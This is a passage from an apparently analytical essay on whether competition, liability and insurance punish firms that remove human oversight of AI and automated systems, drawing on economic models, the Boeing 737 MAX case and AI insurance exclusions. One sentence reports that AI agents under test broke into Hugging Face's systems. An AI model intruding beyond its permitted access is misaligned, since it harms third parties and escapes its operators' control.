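In Dutta and Radner's model, the owner can also choose between safer and riskier ways of earning money. A profit-maximising owner chooses the safer option when capital is almost gone, and the option with the highest average earnings, however risky, when capital is near b*. HanMag Securities did the reverse, according to the exchange official who said its managers put profit ahead of the risk rules after losses had reduced its capital.

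The model fits slow declines better than sudden disasters, because its firms lose money in small steps and can never lose more than they have. HanMag, by contrast, lost more than twice its equity in 143 seconds, and only a reserve larger than that loss could have covered it.

### Can cautious firms raise money?

Dutta and Radner show that investors will usually fund an owner who does not maximise profit, so cautious firms can get started. Firms differ in how much they can earn, and competition for funds forces only the weakest of the firms that get funded to maximise profit. Suppose investors require $1.20 of expected value for each dollar they put in, and a good firm could produce $1.50. Its owner can give investors their $1.20 and keep the remaining 30 cents in the firm as a reserve.

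New firms enter the model at regular intervals, some profit-maximising and some with a chance of lasting forever. The profit-maximisers keep failing, so their number levels off at the number that enter each year multiplied by their average lifetime. The firms that last forever accumulate without limit. Eventually, almost all firms are ones that did not maximise profit.

Immortal firms can take a very long time to catch up with profit-maximising firms. If ten profit-maximising firms enter each year and last 120 years on average, their number levels off at about 1,200. If one immortal firm enters each year, the immortal firms need about 1,200 years to reach that number. The theorem gives good reason to doubt Friedman's conclusion, but a company worried about the next decade can take little comfort from it.

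The result also counts firms equally, whatever their size. Dutta and Radner mention a related model by Dutta and Sundaram in which owners who care about survival come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. The profit-maximisers' share of the wealth may matter more for the future of human oversight than their small numbers.

Dutta and Radner found one case in which investors fund only profit-maximisers, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Real firms are far harder to copy. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to be cheap to copy, and if so, the differences between firms could shrink, leaving owners less room to pay for caution. The profit-maximisers would still fail eventually, but new ones would replace them.

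### Do people choose survival over profit?

*Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) put participants in the position of Dutta and Radner's owners. Each controlled an account whose balance moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up than down. They chose a ceiling for the balance, and the computer paid them any money above it. An account that ran out of cash stayed at zero until the period ended. Each period ended at a random moment, and any money still in the account vanished. Participants played dozens of periods and kept their withdrawals even if they went bankrupt.

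When the most profitable ceiling also gave a good chance of survival, participants moved towards it. When survival and profit conflicted, they persistently set the ceiling too high and hoarded cash, which lowered their earnings. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this. Only withdrawn money was safe, so Oprea shows in the paper's supplement that a participant who wanted safer earnings should have set a lower ceiling. The typical participant could have earned more on average, with less risk, by hoarding less. Oprea concludes that people are biased towards keeping the firm alive. The bias persisted when he varied the feedback, parameters and framing.

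If managers share this bias, they may keep more safeguards than profit alone would justify. But Oprea's participants could watch their balance approach zero, went bankrupt often enough to learn what caused it, and had no rivals. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, which did include rivals, a higher risk of a setback did not reliably make people more careful. Real managers also have their own pay and careers to consider.

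### Markets can remove the wrong firms

Even without chance, competition can favour the worse firm. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) studies firms that grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If their owners are equally patient, firms that maximise profit do drive out firms that use the same technology less profitably, as Friedman expected. But a patient owner of a mediocre firm can outlast an impatient owner of an excellent one by reinvesting more.

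Changing prices can let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same raw material into two goods. Two firms each specialise in a different good, and the other two make a mixture of both. A suitable combination of the specialists could always produce more of both goods from the same material than the mixed producers, so an efficient economy would use only the specialists. But if consumers want the goods in fairly fixed proportions, a small surplus of one good makes its price collapse. The specialists then swing between large profits and large losses, and for some parameter values the two inefficient firms drive both of them out. In simulations, an efficient newcomer could lose everything even if it started with a third of the industry's capital.

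The specialists fail because volatility reduces compound growth. A firm that doubles one year and halves the next is back where it started, while a firm that grows 5% each year is about 10% larger after two years. This supports caution, since steadier earnings can be worth more than higher average earnings.

Blume and Easley conclude that investors can keep unprofitable firms alive by repeatedly giving them money. In another of their examples, one investor always puts an eighth of his money into a wasteful technology. His rival makes forecasts that would be correct if everyone shared them, but drives him out only if the rival starts with more than 99.9% of the wealth. General Motors similarly put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Investors who underestimate the danger of removing oversight could spend years funding firms that remove it.

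Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can also gain an advantage by giving up some profit, and some of its own chance of survival, if this harms its competitors more. A dominant company might automate more than would otherwise suit it and cut its prices, because smaller rivals that had to match those prices would suffer more. It would be less likely to survive than before, but still more likely than its rivals.

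### Growth against ruin

Suppose 100 reckless firms and 100 cautious ones start at the same size. The reckless firms have dropped human oversight and grow 10% a year, but each has a 2% chance of ruin every year. The cautious firms grow 5% a year and never fail.

After 30 years, about 45% of the reckless firms have failed, since 0.98³⁰ is about 0.55. Each survivor is 17.4 times its original size, so the reckless group as a whole is about 9.5 times its original size (0.55 × 17.4), compared with 4.3 times for the cautious group. Cautious firms make up almost two thirds of the companies still in business, but the reckless firms have 69% of the business.

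A reckless group outgrows a cautious one when

(1 + g)(1 − r) > 1 + c

where g and c are the yearly growth rates of reckless and cautious firms, and r is the ruin rate. With growth of 10% and 5%, the two sides are equal at a ruin rate of about 4.5%. At 5%, the reckless group would grow only 3.7-fold in 30 years and fall behind.

The outcome depends on the growth gap as much as the ruin rate, and a gap of five percentage points a year is large. The firm in the earlier example was worth $2 billion and saved $10 million a year by dropping oversight, which is only 0.5% of its value. If it reinvested all the savings, it might grow 5.5% a year instead of 5%. A ruin rate of just under 0.5% would then cancel the advantage, and at a rate of 2% the reckless group would grow only 2.7-fold, against 4.3-fold for the careful group. Competition is therefore a much stronger check on firms that remove oversight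 to save on wages than on firms that gain a large advantage in speed or scale.

Nobody knows the real ruin rate, and it probably would not stay constant. Firms may learn from early failures and become safer, or give their systems larger tasks and become less safe. Growth of 10% a year cannot last forever either. The example also assumes that firms fail independently. If all 100 reckless firms shared one flaw with a 2% chance each year of destroying them all, the average outcome would still be 9.5-fold growth, but the group would either grow 17.4-fold or disappear.

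### What new firms change

The example assumes that no new firms enter and that a ruined company's customers disappear with it. In reality, another company usually takes over the business, as Getco did with Knight's. The table shows how much each group grows over 30 years under different assumptions about what happens after a company is ruined, with the same growth and ruin rates as before.

| After a reckless firm fails | Reckless group | Cautious group |
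|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | 9.5-fold | 4.3-fold |
| A small reckless firm replaces it | 11.7-fold | 4.3-fold |
| A small cautious firm replaces it | 9.5-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Cautious rivals take over all its business | 9.5-fold | 8.4-fold |

Start-ups change little because they are tiny compared with a company that has grown for 20 years. Where the failed firm's customers go matters more. If they all move to cautious rivals, the reckless group still leads, but only slightly. It would lose that lead in the long run if the ruin rate were above about 2.3%, half the earlier threshold.

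The ruined firms' customers probably wouldn't all move to cautious firms. They may not know which firms are cautious, and a reckless rival with lower prices could easily win many of them. If the reckless survivors took all of the ruined firms' business, the failures would not reduce the reckless group's total business, which would grow 17.4-fold.

### Why average growth can mislead a single firm

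The reckless firms grow as a group, but most of their owners would not experience that growth. A gambler who bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and wins or loses the amount staked, maximises expected wealth by betting everything every time. After ten bets, expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting amount.

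The Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. For this coin, the best stake is 20% of current wealth, which gives long-run growth of about 2% per bet. Logarithms suit the purpose because gains and losses multiply. For example, a loss of half and a gain of half together leave the gambler with three quarters of the original money.

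A firm that followed the Kelly criterion would reject any repeated risk of total ruin, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Partial losses give a more useful comparison, so the table assumes that a failure destroys three quarters of the firm, about as much as Knight's share price fell. It shows the yearly failure rate that cancels a given growth advantage over a cautious firm growing 5% a year.

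| Extra growth from dropping oversight | Total loss: average size | 75% loss: average size | 75% loss: long-run growth of one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 points | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 points | 4.5% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 10 points | 8.7% | 11.6% | 6.6% |

With an advantage of five points and a failure rate of 5% a year, reckless firms as a group would outgrow cautious ones because of a few lucky companies, but a typical reckless firm would fall behind in the long run. The last column is the relevant one for an owner who has everything in one firm. An investor who holds shares in all of them can reasonably use the column before it, and will tolerate more risk.

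Even a partial loss can take a long time to repair. A firm that lost three quarters of its size and then grew 10% a year would need about 15 years to return to its original size, and about 30 years to regain its position relative to a cautious rival growing 5% a year. At the same growth rates, it would make up a 4% loss, roughly what the outage may have cost CrowdStrike in subscriptions, in less than a year.

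Markets don't necessarily reward the Kelly criterion. In their survey, Blume and Easley explain that in some asset markets, the trader whose wealth share has the highest expected growth rate eventually owns everything. In their 2002 paper, they conjectured that selection among firms facing uncertainty would similarly favour those with a higher expected logarithm of revenue. But if investors can trade insurance against every possible event, survival depends on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not their attitude to risk. Companies can't buy insurance against everything an AI system might do, so the Kelly criterion is probably the better guide here, though nobody has shown that it applies.

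### When the penalty arrives too late

A cautious firm can have the better long-run policy and still lose its market before its rivals fail. If it competes with ten reckless firms of equal size, each with a 2% annual ruin rate, the chance that none of them fails is about 82% over one year (0.98¹⁰), 36% over five years (0.98⁵⁰) and 13% over ten.

The cautious firm may lose market share even if a rival fails. It starts with one eleventh of the market, or 9.1%. If it grows 5% a year and its rivals grow 10%, its share falls to 7.3% after five years without a failure. If one rival fails and the survivors divide its customers in proportion to their size, the cautious firm's share is 8.1%. Three rivals must fail within the five years for it to end with a larger share than it started with, and the chance of that is about 6%.

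Losing market share does not necessarily kill a company, and this one is still growing. The danger increases if rivals use their savings to cut prices. In Dutta and Radner's model, a cautious owner withdraws $5 million a year from a firm earning $10 million. If a price war cuts average earnings to $6 million, the firm's chance of surviving forever falls from 88% to 34%. The owner could bring that chance back to 88% by cutting the withdrawal to $1 million, but only if the firm's investors agree to wait.

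A cautious firm with plenty of money is in a much better position than one without. Waymo could take its time because Alphabet funded it. A small company that kept human reviewers while ten competitors dropped them might be right about the risk and still go out of business before any of the ten had an accident.

### Why the most successful firms are often the riskiest

While a cautious firm waits, its managers and investors will compare it with the most successful firms in the industry, and that comparison is biased towards risk. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by James March in which winning under intense competition depends more on taking excessive risk than on skill. Suppose two groups of firms have the same average result, but the standard deviation is twice as large in one group. A firm in the steadier group has about a 0.13% chance of a result three standard deviations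 above average. A firm in the riskier group has a 6.7% chance of doing as well, because the same result is only one and a half standard deviations above average for that group. If the groups are the same size, about 98% of the firms that do this well will be risky ones, although they are no better on average.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu proposed a different explanation in 2012. In their model, exceptional success tends to occur where past success makes further success more likely, so early luck can outweigh ability. The most successful may then be less able, on average, than those who did moderately well. This doesn't require competition or greater risk-taking by the winners. March's model, by contrast, explains why top performers are often the riskiest.

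Both effects could apply to firms that delegate heavily to AI. A company that removes oversight and avoids an accident for a few years can use its faster growth to attract capital, customers and staff, which help it grow further. Its early record may reflect good systems, or only that a rare accident has not happened yet. In the worked example, 82 of the 100 reckless firms would still be in business after ten years and would be the largest in the industry, so a manager who copied the market leaders would be copying reckless practices.

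## How much of the loss do a failed firm's owners bear?

In the comparison of reckless and cautious firms, the owners lost their firm if it was ruined. But a failure can do more damage than the firm is worth, and somebody else then bears the rest. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested, but they do not have to pay its remaining debts. This rule makes it easier for companies to raise money, but it also caps L, the cost of a failure to the firm in the break-even condition.

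HanMag Securities lost more than twice its equity, so its owners bore at most 43% of the loss. Creditors and rival brokers bore the rest.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

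Suppose a firm worth $100 million can save $5 million a year by removing human oversight, and that this adds a 2% yearly chance of causing $400 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $8 million a year (2% × $400 million), which is more than the savings, so the change is bad for society overall. But the owners can lose only $100 million, so they expect to lose $2 million a year and come out $3 million ahead, while outsiders bear the other $6 million.

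In general, if H is the total harm and W is what the firm is worth, owners gain from removing oversight when

G > q × min(H, W)

With these numbers, the owners gain from dropping oversight if doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to the yearly probability of disaster (5/100), but society gains only if it adds less than 1.25 points (5/400). If it adds 2 points, the owners would want to keep oversight only if the firm were worth more than $250 million.

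Victims may collect less than the owners lose, because part of the firm's $100 million is the value of its future profits, which may disappear when it fails.

The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose oversight costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%. Under strict liability, oversight lowers the owners' risk by two percentage points, so they gain from it only if the firm is worth more than $250 million. Under negligence, oversight frees the firm from liability altogether, so a firm worth more than about $167 million keeps it. The $100 million firm drops oversight under either rule. The advantage of negligence depends on courts being able to determine how much oversight a given AI system needs, which is difficult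 with a new technology.

Shavell discussed several remedies, including safety regulation and criminal penalties. Governments can also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) noted in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out small firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case.

### Why a failing firm gains from taking more risk

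The problem gets worse as a firm approaches failure. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) examines what happens when the people who make a company's decisions do not bear all the consequences. In one case, a company has debts, and its owners keep the gains from a risky choice while lenders bear part of the losses.

Suppose a firm has $100 million of assets and owes $95 million, which leaves $5 million for its owners. It could run an automated system without checks for a year, with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $30 million. The firm would lose $10 million on average. But the owners would have $15 million if it worked and nothing if it failed, an average of $7.5 million, which is more than the $5 million they have now. The lenders would lose $12.5 million on average.

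If the firm owed only $20 million, the owners' stake would be $80 million, and they would refuse the same gamble because it would reduce their stake to $70 million on average. Economists call the first owners' decision to take the gamble "gambling for resurrection."

In Dutta and Radner's model, by contrast, a profit-maximising owner plays safe when capital is almost gone. But the model's firms have no lenders and lose money in small steps, so an owner cannot push losses onto anyone else and has years of future dividends to protect. A firm that expects to close within months has few dividends left to protect. After HanMag's earlier losses, its managers behaved more like gamblers than like this cautious owner, although their motives are not on record.

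Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or writing limits on risk into the loan. Jensen and Meckling argue that owners therefore pay for the risks lenders expect them to take, which gives owners a reason to accept such limits. Pedestrians hit by a self-driving car have no contract with its maker and cannot protect themselves this way. Lenders therefore do more to discourage gambles that would hurt lenders than gambles that would hurt strangers.

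### Other limits on the owners' loss

Owners can lose less than the whole firm if someone rescues it. Knight's rescue left its old shareholders with about 27% of the company. Governments also rescue firms, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls the carelessness that an expected bailout encourages "charity hazard". Some industry officials already want the American government to stand behind AI companies' liabilities, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. This would weaken owners' incentive to be careful if the government paid the company's bills, but not if it compensated victims only after the owners had lost everything.

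Exchanges can cancel mistaken trades. American exchanges did so after Goldman Sachs's options errors in August 2013, but the Korean exchange did not do so for HanMag, a far smaller firm that was less able to absorb a loss. Cancellation works like free insurance for the firm that made the mistake, except that no insurer inspects the firm's controls. Traders on the other side lose their gains, and any who had already made further trades to offset the first could be left with a loss.

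Contracts can cap what a supplier owes, and CrowdStrike's standard terms probably helped cap what it owed. In AI, such caps shift the remaining risk from the company that built a model to the businesses that use it, and then to consumers, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Parent companies can absorb a subsidiary's losses, as General Motors did for Cruise. The parent's shareholders then pay, and they can close the business, so owners avoid less of the loss this way than in the other ways. But limited liability usually protects a parent too, so a group can put its riskiest work in a small subsidiary and let it go bankrupt. One of Shavell's remedies is for courts to make the parent pay in such cases.

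The table applies these limits to the firm that saves $5 million a year and could cause $400 million of harm. The figures in the last three rows are invented, and the table leaves out lost customers.

| Limit on the loss | Most the owners can lose | Removing oversight pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | 1.25 points a year |
| Limited liability | $100 million | 5 points |
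| Rescue that leaves owners a quarter of the firm | $75 million | 6.7 points |
| Exchange cancels 90% of the loss | $40 million | 12.5 points |
| Contracts cap all claims at $20 million | $20 million | 25 points |

### How Boeing survived the 737 MAX

Boeing's owners lost a great deal of money because of an automation failure, but the company kept its place in the industry. Airlines began flying its 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing presented the plane as an update that would need little extra pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). But the MAX had a new automated flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

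Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Ethiopian investigators found that a damaged sensor preceded the second crash. Investigators also examined how regulators certified the plane and how the crews responded, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had been honest with the Federal Aviation Administration, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. On that view, having pilots at the controls was not enough because they did not know what the system could do.

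Regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each*. Boeing's two agreements with the Justice Department, worth $2.5 billion in 2021 and $1.1 billion in 2025, account for less than a fifth of that. Most of the rest probably came from the grounding and its commercial effects. The two criminal fines totaled $487 million, about 2% of the overall cost.

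The Justice Department's prosecution of Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid and complied with anti-fraud laws for three years. Two days before that period ended, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. The department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. After a change of administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and made a new agreement with Boeing in 2025.

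O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse, though he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to reconsider in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

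An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to one victim's family in August 2026, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. That is more than ten times the roughly $2.7 million per victim from the two Justice Department funds. In July, an appeals court reversed a ruling that had allowed a group lawsuit by investors who say Boeing hid the safety problems, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. Even if the investors win, most of the money would probably come from Boeing and therefore from its present shareholders, so the owners as a whole would recover little.

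Boeing could survive partly because its customers had few alternatives. It and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets, so an airline that wanted to leave Boeing had to wait for planes from Airbus. Boeing is also a major supplier to the American military. A conviction can lead the government to bar a company from its contracts, so both Boeing and the government had a reason to avoid one. It is unclear how much this mattered, since prosecutors said that a trial carried the risk of an acquittal.

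A loss of $20 billion did not reliably make Boeing careful. The Alaska Airlines accident, which was a manufacturing failure rather than an automation failure, happened almost five years after the second 737 MAX crash. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations, some of them connected to that accident. Boeing might have been even more careless without the earlier losses. But limited liability can't explain its behaviour, because its owners were rich enough to pay.

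### What insurers have done about AI

Insurance also moves losses away from owners, but it gives the insurer a reason to prevent them. An insured firm has less to lose from an accident and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by charging careless firms more, inspecting them, making them pay the first part of any loss or refusing to cover them. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. He thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because markets do little to prevent such accidents.

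Shavell's analysis shows why the example firm would not buy enough insurance on its own. At a fair price, full cover for the $400 million harm would cost $8 million a year. The firm would be spending $6 million of that to insure harm its owners would not otherwise bear, so they would rather not buy it.

The government could make the insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the firm has kept its human checks, it can charge $8 million more if the firm drops them. That is more than the $5 million the firm would save, so it keeps the checks. If the insurer can't see whether the checks are in place, compulsory insurance can make things worse. An uninsured firm worth $300 million would keep the checks, because dropping them would lose it an average of $6 million a year, more than the $5 million saved. Once the firm is fully insured at a price that doesn't depend on its care, it no longer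 bears that loss, so it drops the checks.

Insurers are currently closer to the second case. CSIS reports that they often cannot tell which AI models a customer runs, how it supervises them or whether the controls it claims to have exist. Many ordinary policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way.

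Insurers have prepared to remove that cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, wrote three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026 (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). They apply to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest exclusion also removes cover for claims such as defamation. Another removes cover only for claims of that kind, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

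More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to CSIS. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. A lawyer quoted by Jergler expects it to become clear how widely insurers use them as companies renew their policies. But Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers it would advise clients to look elsewhere if they imposed AI exclusions.

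Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several products that appeared in 2025 and 2026, including one with a $25 million limit from Armilla, an AI insurance specialist, and one for small businesses from Munich Re's subsidiary HSB. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million of cover tied to an audit. Such audits could let insurers identify and reward firms that keep their checks.

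Insurance limits are small compared with the largest possible claims. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS. The chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that cover in the billions does not exist.

### Does exclusion strengthen the penalty?

When an insurer excludes AI from a firm's policy, the owners pay for losses that the insurer would have covered, but only until the firm runs out of money. The table compares a firm worth $100 million that has a $50 million policy with the same firm after the exclusion. It leaves out premiums and assumes that victims can collect everything the firm is worth.

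| Harm | Owners' loss, insured | Owners' loss, excluded | Unpaid harm, insured | Unpaid harm, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $0 | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| $120 million | $70 million | $100 million | $0 | $20 million |
| $400 million | $100 million | $100 million | $250 million | $300 million |

For the small accident, exclusion supports the reply to the displacement argument because the owners bear the whole cost again. For the largest, it adds nothing to the owners' loss and leaves the victims with $50 million less. Exclusion therefore increases the penalty most for failures that firms could already survive.

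Insurance exclusions can also discourage delegation before anything goes wrong. CSIS argues that many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as if it were illegal, partly because their customers demand proof of insurance. It worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but for someone who fears over-delegation, slower adoption is a check on it. Exclusions have this effect only if firms know about them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not noticed that they have lost AI cover. Her company sells data for pricing AI risk, so she has a reason to emphasise the problem, but if she is even partly right, many firms will learn that they lack cover only after an accident.

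The victim's own insurer may pay instead. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, concludes that ordinary cyber policies may still cover a business in Hugging Face's position. The operator's cover is more doubtful, since its policy may require a system failure or a wrongful act that is hard to establish. Unless the victim's insurer recovers the money from the operator, careful firms will pay for such attacks through their premiums.

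Proposals for covering larger losses would spread them across AI developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests an insurer that developers own jointly, and a rule that makes the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer still owes. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other's safety. But careful developers would also pay for careless ones, unless the insurer charged riskier members more. Trout doubts that such a specialised insurer will emerge unless the government requires developers to buy catastrophe cover.

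### What owners and managers still lose

Defenders of the competitive check can reply that owners usually still lose heavily in a rescue. In the example, a rescue as harsh as Knight's raises the break-even probability only from 5 to 6.7 percentage points a year, so it deters almost as well as ruin. Contractual liability caps and cancelled trades weaken the penalty far more, but they attract less attention because no firm visibly comes close to failing.

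Managers also have more to lose than the calculation for owners suggests. Boeing replaced its chief executive nine months after the second crash, the head of Equifax resigned after its data breach, and China's regulator banned four Everbright executives for life. A shareholder can own a hundred companies, but managers usually have one job and may hold much of their wealth in the same firm. They may therefore keep checks that owners with many investments would drop.

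An executive who would lose his job over a $40 million accident has little more to fear from one that costs $400 million. Insurance also protects executives from many personal claims. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse this cover if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would put executives' own money at risk, but it might also lead them to discourage staff from writing problems down. Shavell recommended criminal penalties partly because prison can deter people however few assets they have. A company can't go to prison, though, and the criminal case over the 737 MAX that ended in 2025 was against Boeing itself.

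## Why do managers underrate rare failures?

Owners and executives whose losses are limited may accept a risk they understand. But many managers probably also misjudge the risk. Most of them will never experience a failure that happens once in 50 years, and each year without one makes the danger seem smaller.

### How quiet years lower the estimate

*Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) examines banks that lent heavily to countries such as Mexico and Brazil before the debt crisis of 1982. It defines disaster myopia as a tendency to underestimate the probability of rare and very damaging events, and traces it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so their estimate falls as time passes since the last disaster. Once the estimate is low enough, they treat it as zero.

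Of about 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States in the 1920s, only two suffered any interruption in payments during that decade. By 1937, 84% of the bonds were at least partly in default, so an investor who had judged the risk by ten years of experience would have badly underestimated it.

Some of this drift is reasonable. Suppose a manager estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophic failure by dividing the failures on record by the number of firm-years. One failure in 25 firm-years gives 4%. After ten years without a failure, the estimate falls to 1 in 35, or 2.9%, and after 22 it falls to 1 in 47, or 2.1%. This is just below the 2.2% break-even risk for dropping oversight in the first example, so the manager may conclude that dropping it now pays. But if people were checking the system throughout those years, the record understates the risk of running it without oversight.

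Old records also lose their value when conditions change. Guttentag and Herring note that people can estimate the risk of a once-in-25-years flood because centuries of records cover the same plain under much the same climate. But economic conditions change between one disaster and the next. AI systems change faster still, and a company may replace its model several times before it has a single failure to learn from.

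Competition does not reliably correct managers who underrate rare failures. Suppose a borrower has a 2% chance each year of defaulting and repaying nothing. A careful bank has to charge about $2 a year more on every $100 it lends to cover the risk, and a bank that treats the risk as zero can undercut it. Guttentag and Herring point out that the careless bank may survive for decades, and that the careful one may lose its business in the meantime. A firm that pays for human checks has the same problem when rivals leave the cost of a rare failure out of their prices.

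Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove that a bank had disaster myopia, even after a disaster, because a bank that judged the odds correctly could still have been unlucky. The banks may also have expected governments to rescue them.

*Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) uses the same idea to help explain the financial crisis that began in 2007. Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, argued that banks had fitted their risk models to an unusually calm decade. British economic growth had varied more than four times as much over the long run. Regulators asked banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock, which was a 1.4% fall in national output based on the 25 years to 2007, but a 3.8% fall based on the record since 1857. The banks' models looked precise because they used plenty of data, but almost all of it came from good years.

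### Lucky escapes

Near-misses could in principle teach managers about a risk without the harm of a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations often don't learn from them because managers count a lucky escape as a success and feel safer afterwards.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Its examples include a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. The effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the 2012 paper's finding that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk.

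Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 machines instead of 100, and the order fails only because the supplier is out of stock. A manager who thinks the company was lucky will probably limit order sizes, but one who thinks the company can cope with such mistakes probably won't.

AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, says that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings. But a study described in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* found that even professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or hurricane. Most of these studies concern natural hazards, so they are indirect evidence about automation.

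Automated systems may be worse than storms in that their near misses can be invisible. CrowdStrike had five months of near misses before its outage, but nobody knew about them, so nobody could draw the right lesson.

### Short careers and rare failures

A manager can also estimate the risk correctly and still have little reason to care about it. If a firm has a 2% chance of a catastrophic failure each year, a manager who stays five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before one happens (0.98⁵). The chance that four such managers in a row all leave before a failure is about 67%.

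Suppose dropping human oversight saves a firm $10 million a year but adds a 2% annual risk of a failure that costs it $1 billion. On average, the firm loses $10 million a year. But a manager who gets 5% of the savings as a bonus earns $500,000 a year until a failure or the end of the fifth year, or about $2.35 million on average. The chance of a failure in those five years is 9.6%, so the gamble is attractive to the manager unless a failure would cost them personally more than $24 million, and few managers have that much to lose.

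Guttentag and Herring describe the same gap in banks. Loan officers' pay and influence depended on current lending, and an officer had often moved to another job, perhaps at another bank, by the time a loan went bad. The gap grows as failures become rarer and as managers change jobs more often.

Haldane recalls a meeting at which officials asked banks why they tested themselves only against mild shocks. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. In a shock that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank.

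Comparison with rivals also pushes managers to underrate rare failures. Haldane reports that firms competed for higher returns during the boom, and that risk managers lost influence when returns were high and risks looked low. In a year when no reckless rival fails, caution appears only to reduce profit. Copying rivals is also safer for a manager's career, because a failure shared with everyone else is easier to excuse.

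### How hidden risk can look like skill

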